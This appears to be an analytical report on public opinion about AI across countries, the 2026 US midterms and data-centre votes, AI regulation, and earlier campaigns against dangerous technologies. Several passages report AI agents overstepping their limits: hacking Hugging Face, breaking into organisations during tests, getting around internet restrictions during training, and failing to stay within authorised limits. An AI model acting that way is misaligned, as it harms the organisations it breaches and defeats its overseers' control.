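In many countries, people who know more about AI are less worried about it. Among Germans who had heard a lot about AI, 26% were mainly concerned, compared with 41% of those who had heard little or nothing. In the United States, however, awareness and concern have risen together since 2022. Hindustan Times' *Is AI a 'first world problem' right now?* suggests that people in poorer countries may worry less because they know less about AI, but given results like Germany's, campaigners can't assume that publicity would make Indian opinion resemble American opinion.

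India matters most because the coalition would need its population. In Pew's 2025 survey, only 19% of Indians were mainly concerned about AI, and about a quarter gave no answer. But opinion there may be changing quickly. In the Ipsos AI Monitor, an annual international survey, the share of Indians who said AI products made them nervous rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, which Stanford HAI reports was the sharpest increase in any country surveyed. Ipsos's Indian sample mainly represents city dwellers, who may have encountered AI sooner than the rest of the country.

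National averages also hide how much people within a country disagree. In *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026) analysed 2024 data from 29 countries on attitudes to job losses, driverless cars and robotic surgery, and found that differences between countries explained only 5% to 7% of the variation. So every government in a coalition would have many citizens who are worried about AI and many who are enthusiastic.

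### More hope, depending on the question

People in poorer countries seem much more hopeful about AI's benefits. In June 2026 Public First, a British research firm, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. According to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, Nigerians were the most likely on balance to think AI would make society better, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Americans and Canadians were the most negative. Just over a third of all respondents ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, more than chose immigration or energy security.

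Brazil shows how much a question's wording matters. It was among the most hopeful countries in Public First's polling, yet in Pew's 2025 survey 48% of Brazilians were more concerned than excited about AI, nearly the same share as in the United States. Both results can be true, since a person can expect AI to improve society overall and still feel uneasy about its spread into daily life.

Two international surveys published in September 2026 seem to contradict each other on how people feel about AI. In Pew's survey, Israel was the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings in 34 of 37 countries. Pew asked people to weigh excitement against concern and offered a middle answer, which 41% chose in the median country. A campaigner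 could cite Pew and an AI company could cite Gallup without either misquoting the results. Gallup's own account, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), also notes high levels of worry in Western countries.

The Ipsos AI Monitor asks about hopes and fears separately, so people can report both. In March and April 2025 it surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries. Some 59% agreed that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% agreed that such products made them nervous, so at least a tenth agreed with both. Ipsos (2026) reports that in the next edition, which covered 32 countries, attitudes had changed little since the jump in 2023 that followed the launch of ChatGPT.

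### Whom people trust to make the rules

In 2025 Pew also asked whom people trusted to regulate AI effectively. Across 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. In the twelve places Pew added in 2026, China led with 43%, followed by the United States at 35% and the European Union at 34%, according to Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026). Pew surveyed different places in the two years, so the figures do not show that China overtook the European Union. They suggest that a coalition led by the European Union would start with less goodwill in Pakistan or Malaysia than in Germany.

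People's trust in their own government to regulate AI varies widely between countries. In 2025 a median of 55% trusted their own country to do so effectively, with national figures ranging from 22% in Greece to 89% in India. In the United States 44% did, with Republicans more trusting than Democrats. In the 2026 survey, people in half of the twelve places trusted their own country more than China, the United States or the European Union. In the Ipsos survey, which asked about regulating AI "responsibly", 31% of Americans trusted their government, the lowest share in any country it covered.

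Distrust of government makes people disagree about who should regulate AI, but it does not make them oppose regulation. In a December 2025 poll of American voters, 28% preferred the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. An independent body may be easier to agree on. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) describes a spring 2024 survey in which majorities in all 11 countries wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI. Support ranged from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain. The authority could be national, though, so this is not evidence of support for a global regulator.

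### What Chinese people think

Pew's AI surveys do not include China, and the best available figures for it come from Ipsos. According to Stanford HAI's account of the 2025 data, respondents in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI, and fewer than half in either country were nervous about it. More than 80% of Chinese respondents expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, and 78% expected it to save them time.

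These numbers warrant caution because Ipsos's Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and affluent than the population as a whole. Such people probably have more to gain from AI than farmers or factory workers. Respondents may also avoid criticising a technology that their government promotes. In a study published in 2024, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found that over 90% of Chinese respondents expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly, but between 50% and 70% did when the researchers used a method that hid individual answers.

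Saying that AI saves time is much less risky than criticising the party, so answers about AI products may be fairly honest. Indonesians and Thais, who live under different governments, are enthusiastic too. But answers about consumer products don't show whether Chinese people would want their government to stop developing superintelligence if the United States did the same. Answering that question could mean disagreeing with state policy.

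### Slow, pause, ban or regulate

Americans have answered far more questions about restraint than anyone else, but pollsters differ in how they find respondents. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five random-sample surveys, and all five found more negative than positive views of AI. He excluded online panels that anyone can join because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew asked a random sample the same question and got 3%.

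The table below therefore mixes stronger and weaker evidence. Three of its polls used random samples: the AP-NORC poll in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the survey of 1,001 registered voters in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online for Politico. CBS and YouGov interviewed 2,051 for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

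The other two surveys come from organisations that campaign for tighter control of AI. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* describes the AI Policy Institute's survey of 1,001 voters. Public Citizen, itself an advocacy group, summarises the Future of Life Institute's results.

| What the question offered | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards for AI companies | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 86% support |
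| Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | Fox News, December 2025 | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |
| Slow down or speed up | AI Policy Institute, 2023 (campaigner) | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Too fast, about right or too slow | AP-NORC, October 2026 | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| No expert-level AI until it is proven safe, or ever | Future of Life Institute, October 2025 (campaigner) | 57% |
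| Pause to reduce risks, or continue for the benefits | Public First, September 2026 | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| No expert-level AI, ever | Future of Life Institute, October 2025 (campaigner) | 17% |
| A complete stop, with slowing down as an alternative | CBS, September 2026 | Very few |

Support generally falls as the measure becomes stricter. The Public First and CBS polls are the most comparable, because both took place online within the same week. In one, nearly half of Americans chose a pause when the alternative was to carry on. In the other, which also let them choose to slow down, hardly anyone wanted a full stop. Many supporters of a pause may therefore have wanted a slower pace and chosen the closest answer available.

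In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 17% thought nobody should ever develop expert-level AI, and another 40% would stop it only until it was proven controllable and safe. The institute also reported that 64% would apply a similar condition to superhuman AI or never allow it at all. Most of those people would allow development to resume if they received enough assurance, though a politician could describe the results as support for a ban. People who would accept such assurance might disagree with MIRI about how much is enough.

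Some differences between the polls come from the answers they offered. Fox gave voters two choices, while Public First also let people say they didn't know. Excluding the undecided raises Public First's support for a pause from 48% to about 61%, close to the AP-NORC figure for "too fast". The similarity is partly a coincidence, since a person who thinks AI is moving too fast may still prefer rules on testing to a pause.

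### How many people fear extinction

Estimates of how many Americans fear that AI could end humanity range from about one in six to nearly three in four. In the Public First poll, 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The share counted as fearful is 17%, 37% if it includes those who saw a significant risk, or 63% if it also includes those who saw a moderate one.

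Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults for ABC News and the Washington Post in October 2026 and found that 33% saw a high risk of extinction and 57% thought AI was bad for society. The 33% is close to the 37% who saw at least a significant risk. Quinnipiac's figure of 73% is much higher because it counts people who are "somewhat" or "very" concerned that future AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, which could include people who put the chance at one in a thousand.

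Public First also polled Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain on the same dates in September. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* reports a sample of more than 2,000 people in each country and a margin of error of 2.2 points. Across the six countries, 55% to 65% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Support for a pause was highest in Britain, at 51%, and lowest in Germany, at 45%, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. The results may partly reflect alarming news, since they came days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning and the company's chief executive called for slower development.

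The question also included a reason for each answer. People could support a pause because AI was already good enough and stopping would reduce the risks, or support continuing because of significant benefits. The split might have been different if the question had given another reason for continuing, such as keeping ahead of China.

### Who pays for the question

Campaigners' polls tend to find strong support for restraint, but they are not necessarily wrong. The AI Policy Institute's 72% from 2023 is not far from AP-NORC's 64% in 2026, although one question asked about policy and the other about speed. Sponsors mainly influence which questions are asked. For example, a group that wants a halt has little reason to ask how much money people would give up for one.

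Ipsos (2026) surveyed roughly 21,000 adults in 21 countries for Google in autumn 2025. One question, which Stanford HAI reproduces, asked people to choose between protecting industries through regulation and advancing science, medicine and other fields. Advancing science and other fields was chosen by 58%, and protecting industries by 41%. But "protecting industries" suggests shielding companies from competition, which few people who worry about losing control of AI would recognise as their concern, so the result cannot be compared with the 86% of Americans who support independent safety standards.

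### What people would give up

Some questions do involve a sacrifice. In the September Public First poll, 53% of Canadians and Britons would accept their country falling behind in AI if that made it safer, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026). Neither country leads in AI, so they would be giving up less than Americans. Nearly half of Donald Trump's 2024 voters said the United States should not fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

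In the AP-NORC poll, Americans rated several goals without having to choose between them. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Roughly half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. These results are encouraging for supporters of restraint, but they do not show what people would choose if keeping control meant losing to China.

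Experiments can test such choices better by changing one condition at a time. In the 11-country survey described by Social Europe, researchers gave people different scenarios for AI at work. Across the political spectrum, demand for strict rules was highest when AI destroyed jobs without raising profits, and fell sharply when it also created new jobs. If superintelligence arrives while employment is rising, public demand for restraint could weaken while the risk of losing control stays the same.

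Support for international agreements also depends on their terms. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Demanding Results* (2025), based on a Focaldata survey of 36,405 people in 34 countries, found that people were far less likely to support more cooperation if it did not benefit them directly. Focaldata's *Public support for principles of international cooperation across 34 countries* (2026) describes another survey on the subject, conducted in July and August 2026 with 35,339 people in 34 countries, including China. Both studies concern cooperation in general, and someone who favours cooperation on disease or trade may still oppose limits on AI.

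A conjoint experiment comes closer to a real decision. Researchers ask people to choose between two agreements whose features vary at random, then calculate how much each feature affects the choice. In a 2013 study, Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve used this method to ask people in Britain, France, Germany and the United States about climate agreements. People preferred agreements that cost less, included more countries and imposed small sanctions on countries that broke their promises.

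If people judge AI agreements the same way, a mutual halt would be more popular than a one-sided one, and India's membership would help persuade voters in Germany. But the heavy sanctions that might be needed to hold the coalition together could reduce public support for it, especially once voters learned that their own country would pay for them too.

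## How public worry turned into votes and policy in 2026

In November 2026, Americans could vote on AI on a large scale for the first time. Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, and voters opposed data centres in nearly every local contest about them. Analysts disagree about how much AI had to do with the Democratic victory, and none of these results has so far limited what AI developers may build.

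### From electricity bills to hacking by AI agents

Opposition began with data centres, which use a lot of electricity and water. In September 2025 a poll found that only 44% of Americans would welcome one nearby. After state elections that November, Fortune (2025) wrote that the issue appeared to have resonated with voters, although no exit poll could yet confirm it. By August 2026 PBS News was covering angry public meetings in Minnesota, Virginia and New Jersey, where residents complained about noise, property values and water. *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* (Levy, 2026) described the opposition as snowballing and noted that President Trump had defended the industry.

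AI systems acting on their own became a political issue in July. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that the intruders were probably its own AI agents, whose hacking abilities it had been testing. METR, an independent evaluator, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests.

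Many of the loudest warnings that followed came from inside the industry. Employees addressed the speed of AI development in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that the industry had to control the pace of development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed.

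Amodei and Altman then addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September. Amodei said badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity, and Altman said people could lose control of the future to it, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, replied that such worries were no reason to pause development. Britain's Foreign Secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not ignore the executives, and promised to make control of AI central to G20 discussions when Britain leads the group in 2027.

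Such warnings carry weight because slower development could cost the companies money, but they may also be self-serving. Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, suspects that some industry leaders want regulation that does not require too much of them (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

### How much attention AI gained

Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, regularly asks Americans to choose the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI tripled in ten months, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The table compares this with the share who view AI favourably, taken from Boudreau's *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (2026) and Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few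 Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026).

| Survey | AI among top five issues | View of AI: favourable, unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7% | 49%, 41% |
| August 2026 | 11% | not reported |
| September 2026 | 16% | 42%, 51% |
| October 2026 | 21% | 46%, 45% |

The share of people who made AI a priority rose four points in the eight months to August and ten in the next two. The faster rise followed the July incidents, but it also coincided with the executives' warnings and the election campaign, so it is unclear from these polls how much each contributed. AI also became more popular between September and October while more people made it a priority, so some of the new attention may have come from people who liked the technology and wanted better rules for it. In the October survey, 57% of those who said they loved AI wanted more regulation.

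By then AI ranked level with crime and taxes, but it was still behind jobs and healthcare, and far behind inflation and the cost of living, which 61% chose.

### How many voters cared

Polls taken around the election differ widely on AI's importance. The highest figure comes from an NBC News exit poll reported by Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. The lowest come from a New York Times/Siena poll cited by the libertarian think tank Cato Institute, and from the Republican polling firm Cygnal, whose founder discussed its results with Newsweek. The result of an AP-NORC poll, described in Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*, falls in between.

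| What the poll asked about | Poll | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| How much AI and data centres mattered to the vote for Congress | NBC exit poll, November | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| Whether new AI laws should be a high priority for Congress | AP-NORC, October | About 40% |
| Top five issues for the president and Congress | Navigator, October | 21% |
| The most important issue in the vote for Congress | New York Times/Siena, October | Under 1% |
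| What drove the vote | Cygnal, after the election | 1% |

These results are compatible because a voter can call several factors crucial but name only one issue as the most important. Asking about AI by name also reminds people that they care about it. NBC's combined 56% is a reasonable estimate of how many voters thought AI was important, but it greatly overstates how many chose a candidate because of it.

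Even 1% of voters could matter in a close race, because the margin would change by two points if they switched from the Republican to the Democrat over AI. But some of the voters who put AI first would have backed the Democrat anyway, so their effect was probably smaller.

The Cato Institute also points to a Gallup poll in which voters ranked AI and data centres tenth of eleven issues, ahead only of climate change. Cato opposes most AI regulation, so it has a reason to play down the backlash, but its doubts about how much the issue matters to voters are well founded. They rest on several pollsters' work, and Cygnal and Navigator, from opposite political sides, also found AI far behind the economy.

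Members of Congress may respond to concern about AI even if few people vote on it today, because they have to consider whether an opponent could make it a voting issue at the next election. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, voters placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

### The results

PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Democrats also won Senate seats in Texas and Ohio after campaigning prominently on data centres.

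Texas tightened its policy on data centres before anyone voted. Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had said in 2025 that the state would be the epicentre of AI development, but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. After the campaign group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits, Texas shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who said he had paused permits "in name only" and promised a moratorium on construction. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, also became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, and won.

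Local voters in ten states decided 41 ballot measures on data center development and opposed development in 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*).

| Type of measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Limited data centres or expressed opposition to them | Voters approved 27 |
| Supported or eased construction | Voters rejected 13 |
| Required extra review of developments (Harwood, North Dakota) | Voters rejected it |

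The 27 included five full bans and twelve partial ones. Others were milder. *From data centers to abortion, voters decided on a range of ballot* (Javaid, 2026) mentions size limits and public hearing requirements. Counts vary slightly between sources, partly because some results came in late.

The Cato Institute warns against treating the ballot results as a national verdict, since 21 of the measures were in Ohio. The places that voted also may not be typical, because data centres usually reach the ballot where people are already fighting over one. But opposition extends beyond those places, as 76% of voters in the NBC exit poll opposed a new data centre in their own community. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, also saw little difference in how Democratic and Republican areas voted on the measures.

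### Living costs, Iran and President Trump

Democrats had good reason to expect gains even without a backlash against AI. Between 1946 and 2022, the president's party lost House seats in every midterm except 1998 and 2002. In the October AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten registered voters wanted Congress to make lowering the cost of living one of its highest priorities. About seven in ten said the same of ending the war with Iran, and about four in ten said the same of new AI laws.

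Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. The polls give little support to that view. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that most Republicans opposed a local data centre but predominantly voted for Republican candidates. If AI had dominated the election, many more of them should have crossed party lines.

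The evidence for a smaller effect is better. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, an article by survey researchers, describes their August poll of 1,000 American adults. Among opponents of data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. Opponents remained more likely to support Democrats after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographic differences.

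The survey cannot establish whether voters' opposition to data centres came before their dislike of Trump. Trump had defended data centres, telling Americans that they could do without them if they wanted to live in "squalor". Some voters may have turned against data centres because they disliked him, and would have voted for Democrats anyway.

Living costs are only partly a rival explanation, however, because a voter who blamed a data centre for her electricity bill could have told a pollster that her main issue was the cost of living. Democratic campaigners deliberately linked the two. Polls that separate them may therefore understate how much data centres contributed. The overlap also makes it harder to interpret a vote against data centres as a vote about AI.

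### What a vote against a data centre means

Most opponents of data centres do not seem to have superintelligence in mind. When the August study asked opponents to give their reasons in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. In Navigator's September survey, the leading concerns about data centres were energy use and higher bills, at 44%, and water, at 38%.

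Developers could address many of these complaints without slowing AI. They could pay for their own power stations, use less water or build further from houses. When Navigator Research tested two messages with Americans in December 2025, building data centres while protecting consumers and the environment scored a net +44, compared with +4 for slowing or stopping construction. Opposition to a local data centre then rose from 32% to 58% by September, but some opponents might still accept one on better terms.

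Broader worries about AI contribute to opposition to data centres. CBS found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good tended to oppose local data centres, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard a more general complaint that the world was changing faster and slipping out of people's control. Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, recalled focus groups in which people called data centres "soulless". When he explained that such buildings supported GPS and Netflix, they replied that those services already worked and asked why more data centres were needed.

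A few candidates addressed superintelligence directly. Curi (2026) reports in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, wanted to ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI. He also tied AI to jobs and affordability, so his race could not show how much support a ban had on its own. After winning in Georgia, Senator Jon Ossoff attacked technology bosses who build bunkers while warning that their own products could cause human extinction. That criticism did not commit him to a halt.

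Local opposition to data centres could slow AI, whatever the opponents' motives, because developers need somewhere to put their chips. GLJ Research estimates that Texas accounts for about a quarter of the American data-centre capacity due to open by 2030. If the country's stock of AI chips would otherwise triple each year, and a Texan moratorium removed a quarter of each year's additions, the stock would take about 14 months to triple instead of 12. The delay would be shorter still if developers moved their projects to other states.

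Developers could also build abroad. The Cato Institute notes that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia. American opposition could give other governments more bargaining power, because they would host more of the industry's data centres. Days after the election, Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres overseas. If he did so, fewer data centres would move abroad, and developers would still have to seek permission from American towns.

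### What the campaign money bought

Two networks of super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI policy. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wanted stricter rules and received money from Amodei and other supporters of AI safety. The totals below come from NDTV Profit, which compiled them before two of Leading the Future's races were called.

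| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |

Leading the Future's higher win rate is weak evidence of its influence. It spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). A group that backed 40 candidates who each had a 97% chance of winning and eight who each had an even chance would expect about 43 winners, more than Leading the Future had, even if its money had no effect.

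A fair test would compare each result with the candidate's chances before the money arrived and allow for the Democratic wave. Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, but so did many other Republicans. In South Carolina, affiliates of Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The money was not enough to elect Graham, but nobody can know how she would have done without it.

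Both networks made their largest effort in a Democratic primary in New York in June. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that they spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law. This was more than two-fifths of their primary spending. Leading the Future succeeded in defeating Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

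The race also lost the winners some donor support. After objections from OpenAI employees, Brockman dropped a planned donation of $25 million, and another major donor later distanced himself from the group. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Observers he interviewed thought the networks had realised how unpopular the industry was. If they were right, public hostility weakened the lobbying advantage that Olson's theory predicts for a small, rich industry, at least in close elections.

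Even without election victories, a lobbying group can use contacts with members in safe seats to weaken or delay a bill. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million left, but it cannot count on everyone it helped. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the main recipients of its money, supports federal guardrails on AI. Public First's successes do not measure public demand any better, because much of its money also came from the technology industry. Curi reports that advertisements from both networks largely avoided AI.

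### What states have required

California and New York had imposed duties on frontier developers before AI became a major election issue. California's law, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries give regulators some information about systems that European market rules mostly do not cover.

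New York's RAISE Act, which Bores co-wrote, became law in December 2025. From January 2027, it will require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither state limits how capable a model may become. Illinois regulates how employers use AI. Since January 2026, it has banned uses that discriminate against workers and required employers to disclose when they use AI in decisions such as hiring.

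State laws can have a Brussels effect within the United States. The Cato Institute considers this a problem because legislators in California or New York could in effect regulate the whole country. It counts over 1,000 AI bills in the last two state legislative sessions and expects more state action if Congress remains deadlocked. Two prominent state legislators who favor restraint won House seats with help from Public First: Scott Wiener, who wrote the California law, and Manny Rutinel, who sponsored a broad AI law in Colorado.

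### What Washington has done

President Trump has responded to public worry much less than the states have. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, so nobody can enforce it in court. Trump has refused to slow development, citing competition with China, and on the day of the signing he vowed never to "stifle" AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 67% of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI.

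Congress began reacting to the hacking incidents before the election. In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who had already criticised data centres, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Since the election, some Democrats have called for hearings or new restrictions, and Senator Bernie Sanders has cited the local votes in calling for a national ban on data centres. Congress does not appear to have passed any limit on frontier AI development since the election. The new members take their seats in January 2027.

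Democrats could not impose rules by themselves even if they won both chambers. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, and Congress can override a presidential veto only with two-thirds of each chamber, so a law that Trump opposed would need many Republican votes. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, has cited the 60-vote requirement as a reason for advocates to seek a broad coalition.

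Requirements to report incidents and test models before release still look like the most achievable federal limits on frontier developers. Rules on chatbots for children may pass sooner, but they would do nothing about superintelligence. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members of Congress now fear voters on this issue more than they fear the industry's money. But legislators could satisfy many of those voters with a bill that protects electricity customers, which is easier to write than one that governs the training of AI models.

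### What caused the restraint so far

The order of events rules out some explanations. A law signed in 2025 cannot have been a response to an attack in July 2026, and a company that paused training in August was not responding to the November election results. The table gives the most plausible main cause of each measure.

| Measure | Date | Most plausible main cause |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York safety laws | September and December 2025 | Legislators and safety advocates |
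| Pauses in OpenAI's training | August and September 2026 | Incidents involving its own agents |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Incidents and executives' warnings, perhaps with public concern |
| Texas halt to data-centre permits | 2026, before the election | Public opposition |
| Local bans and limits | November 2026 | Votes |

Public pressure most clearly affected where companies may build. The measures that directly interrupted frontier development came from OpenAI, itself a developer. It paused some of its training for two weeks in August, and in September it announced a wider pause after one of its agents got around internet restrictions during training. It also shelved the planned October release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Concern about its reputation or future laws may have encouraged OpenAI to act, but its own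 failures gave it an immediate reason.

The accord is harder to explain. Trump signed it five weeks before an election, when voters were paying more attention to AI and disapproved of his record on it. The companies had also been asking for common standards, and both sides had to answer for the hacking incidents. Public concern may have affected the timing, but it did not produce the enforceable rule that most Americans say they want.

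A company can end its own pause whenever it chooses, whereas a law would bind both the company and its rivals. Voters have not yet won such a law at the federal level, but they have made it riskier for politicians to side openly with the industry. The Congress that meets in January will be the first to legislate under that pressure.

### Channels for public worry in China

Chinese citizens can complain through local hotlines, comment on draft regulations and discuss some problems online. Journalists and delegates to the national legislature can also take up complaints. These channels work best when a grievance is specific and officials can fix it without admitting that a central policy was wrong.

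The clearest example involving algorithms concerns delivery riders. In September 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* described how delivery apps set such short deadlines that riders broke traffic laws and risked their lives. The article caused widespread anger. In July 2021 seven government agencies told the platforms not to base riders' targets on the strictest possible algorithm, and rules in force since March 2022 require companies that manage workers by algorithm to protect those workers' rights. The government was already tightening control over technology companies, so public anger was probably one cause among several.

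Consultation can also weaken rules. The Chinese government invited comments on draft regulations for generative AI in April 2023, then issued a softer version that July, which exempted research and development not offered to the public. Companies and technical experts had strong reasons to ask for that change. New rules on humanlike AI services, which took effect in July 2026, address how people use AI products, including the risk that users become emotionally dependent on them. ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to disable custom humanlike agents.

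There is no comparable public evidence that worry about superintelligence has changed Chinese policy. Limiting a delivery app or a chatbot fits the government's aim of keeping order, but halting frontier research would conflict with its ambition to lead in AI. Private warnings from Chinese experts to officials might matter more than public opinion, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether officials had listened.

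## What earlier campaigns against dangerous technologies achieved

Public pressure has not yet produced a legal limit on how capable AI systems may become. Older campaigns against dangerous technologies have had decades to succeed or fail, and in several of them weaker states worked alongside protesters. The table gives the years from the first organised demand until a binding rule took effect. The starting dates are debatable because people had usually raised objections earlier.

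| Aim | Who pressed | Main means | What the powers with the technology did | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End nuclear testing | India, other non-aligned states, peace groups | Protest, diplomacy | Stopped testing above ground, continued below it | 9 (1954 to 1963) |
| Stop the spread of nuclear weapons | Ireland, then non-aligned states | UN resolutions, bargaining over their own signatures | Kept their weapons, promised to negotiate disarmament | 11 (1958 to 1970) |
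| Protect the ozone layer | American environmental groups, then the US and Nordic governments | Petitions, science, trade limits | Phased out the chemicals | 14 (1974 to 1989) |
| Freeze nuclear arsenals | American peace groups | Referendums, marches, Congress | Opened arms talks earlier, never agreed to a freeze | No rule |
| Ban landmines | Campaign groups, Canada and other middle powers | A treaty outside the usual UN talks | Stayed out | 6 (1992 to 1999), members only |
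| Ban nuclear weapons | Campaign groups, mostly non-nuclear states | A treaty adopted by UN vote | Stayed out | 14 (2007 to 2021), members only |

Even the fastest of these campaigns took longer than the year or two that the most pessimistic forecasts leave for AI.

### Fallout and the test ban

In March 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific reached a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and a crew member later died. Within weeks Indian prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru called for a halt to testing. Public alarm grew as scientists studied how strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, was getting into food. In 1957 prominent Americans founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE, to demand an immediate end to tests, and similar groups appeared around the world.

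Foreign opinion troubled President Eisenhower as early as May 1954, when he told his advisers, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers" (Burr and Montford 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). The Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests in March 1958, and that autumn the United States and Britain joined it in a moratorium that lasted almost three years. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf (2018) writes in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* that Eisenhower preferred other arms-control ideas, but protest at home and abroad made his administration put testing first.

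Protesters had much less influence over the terms. Air samples can reveal an explosion in the atmosphere from far away, but an underground one can look like an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspections on Soviet territory. It first asked for about 20 a year, and President Kennedy was eventually willing to consider five, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three. Eight non-aligned countries joined five from each Cold War bloc at the Geneva talks, according to ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), but the compromise the eight proposed in 1962 did not settle the dispute. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned all tests except underground ones, which they could not agree how to check.

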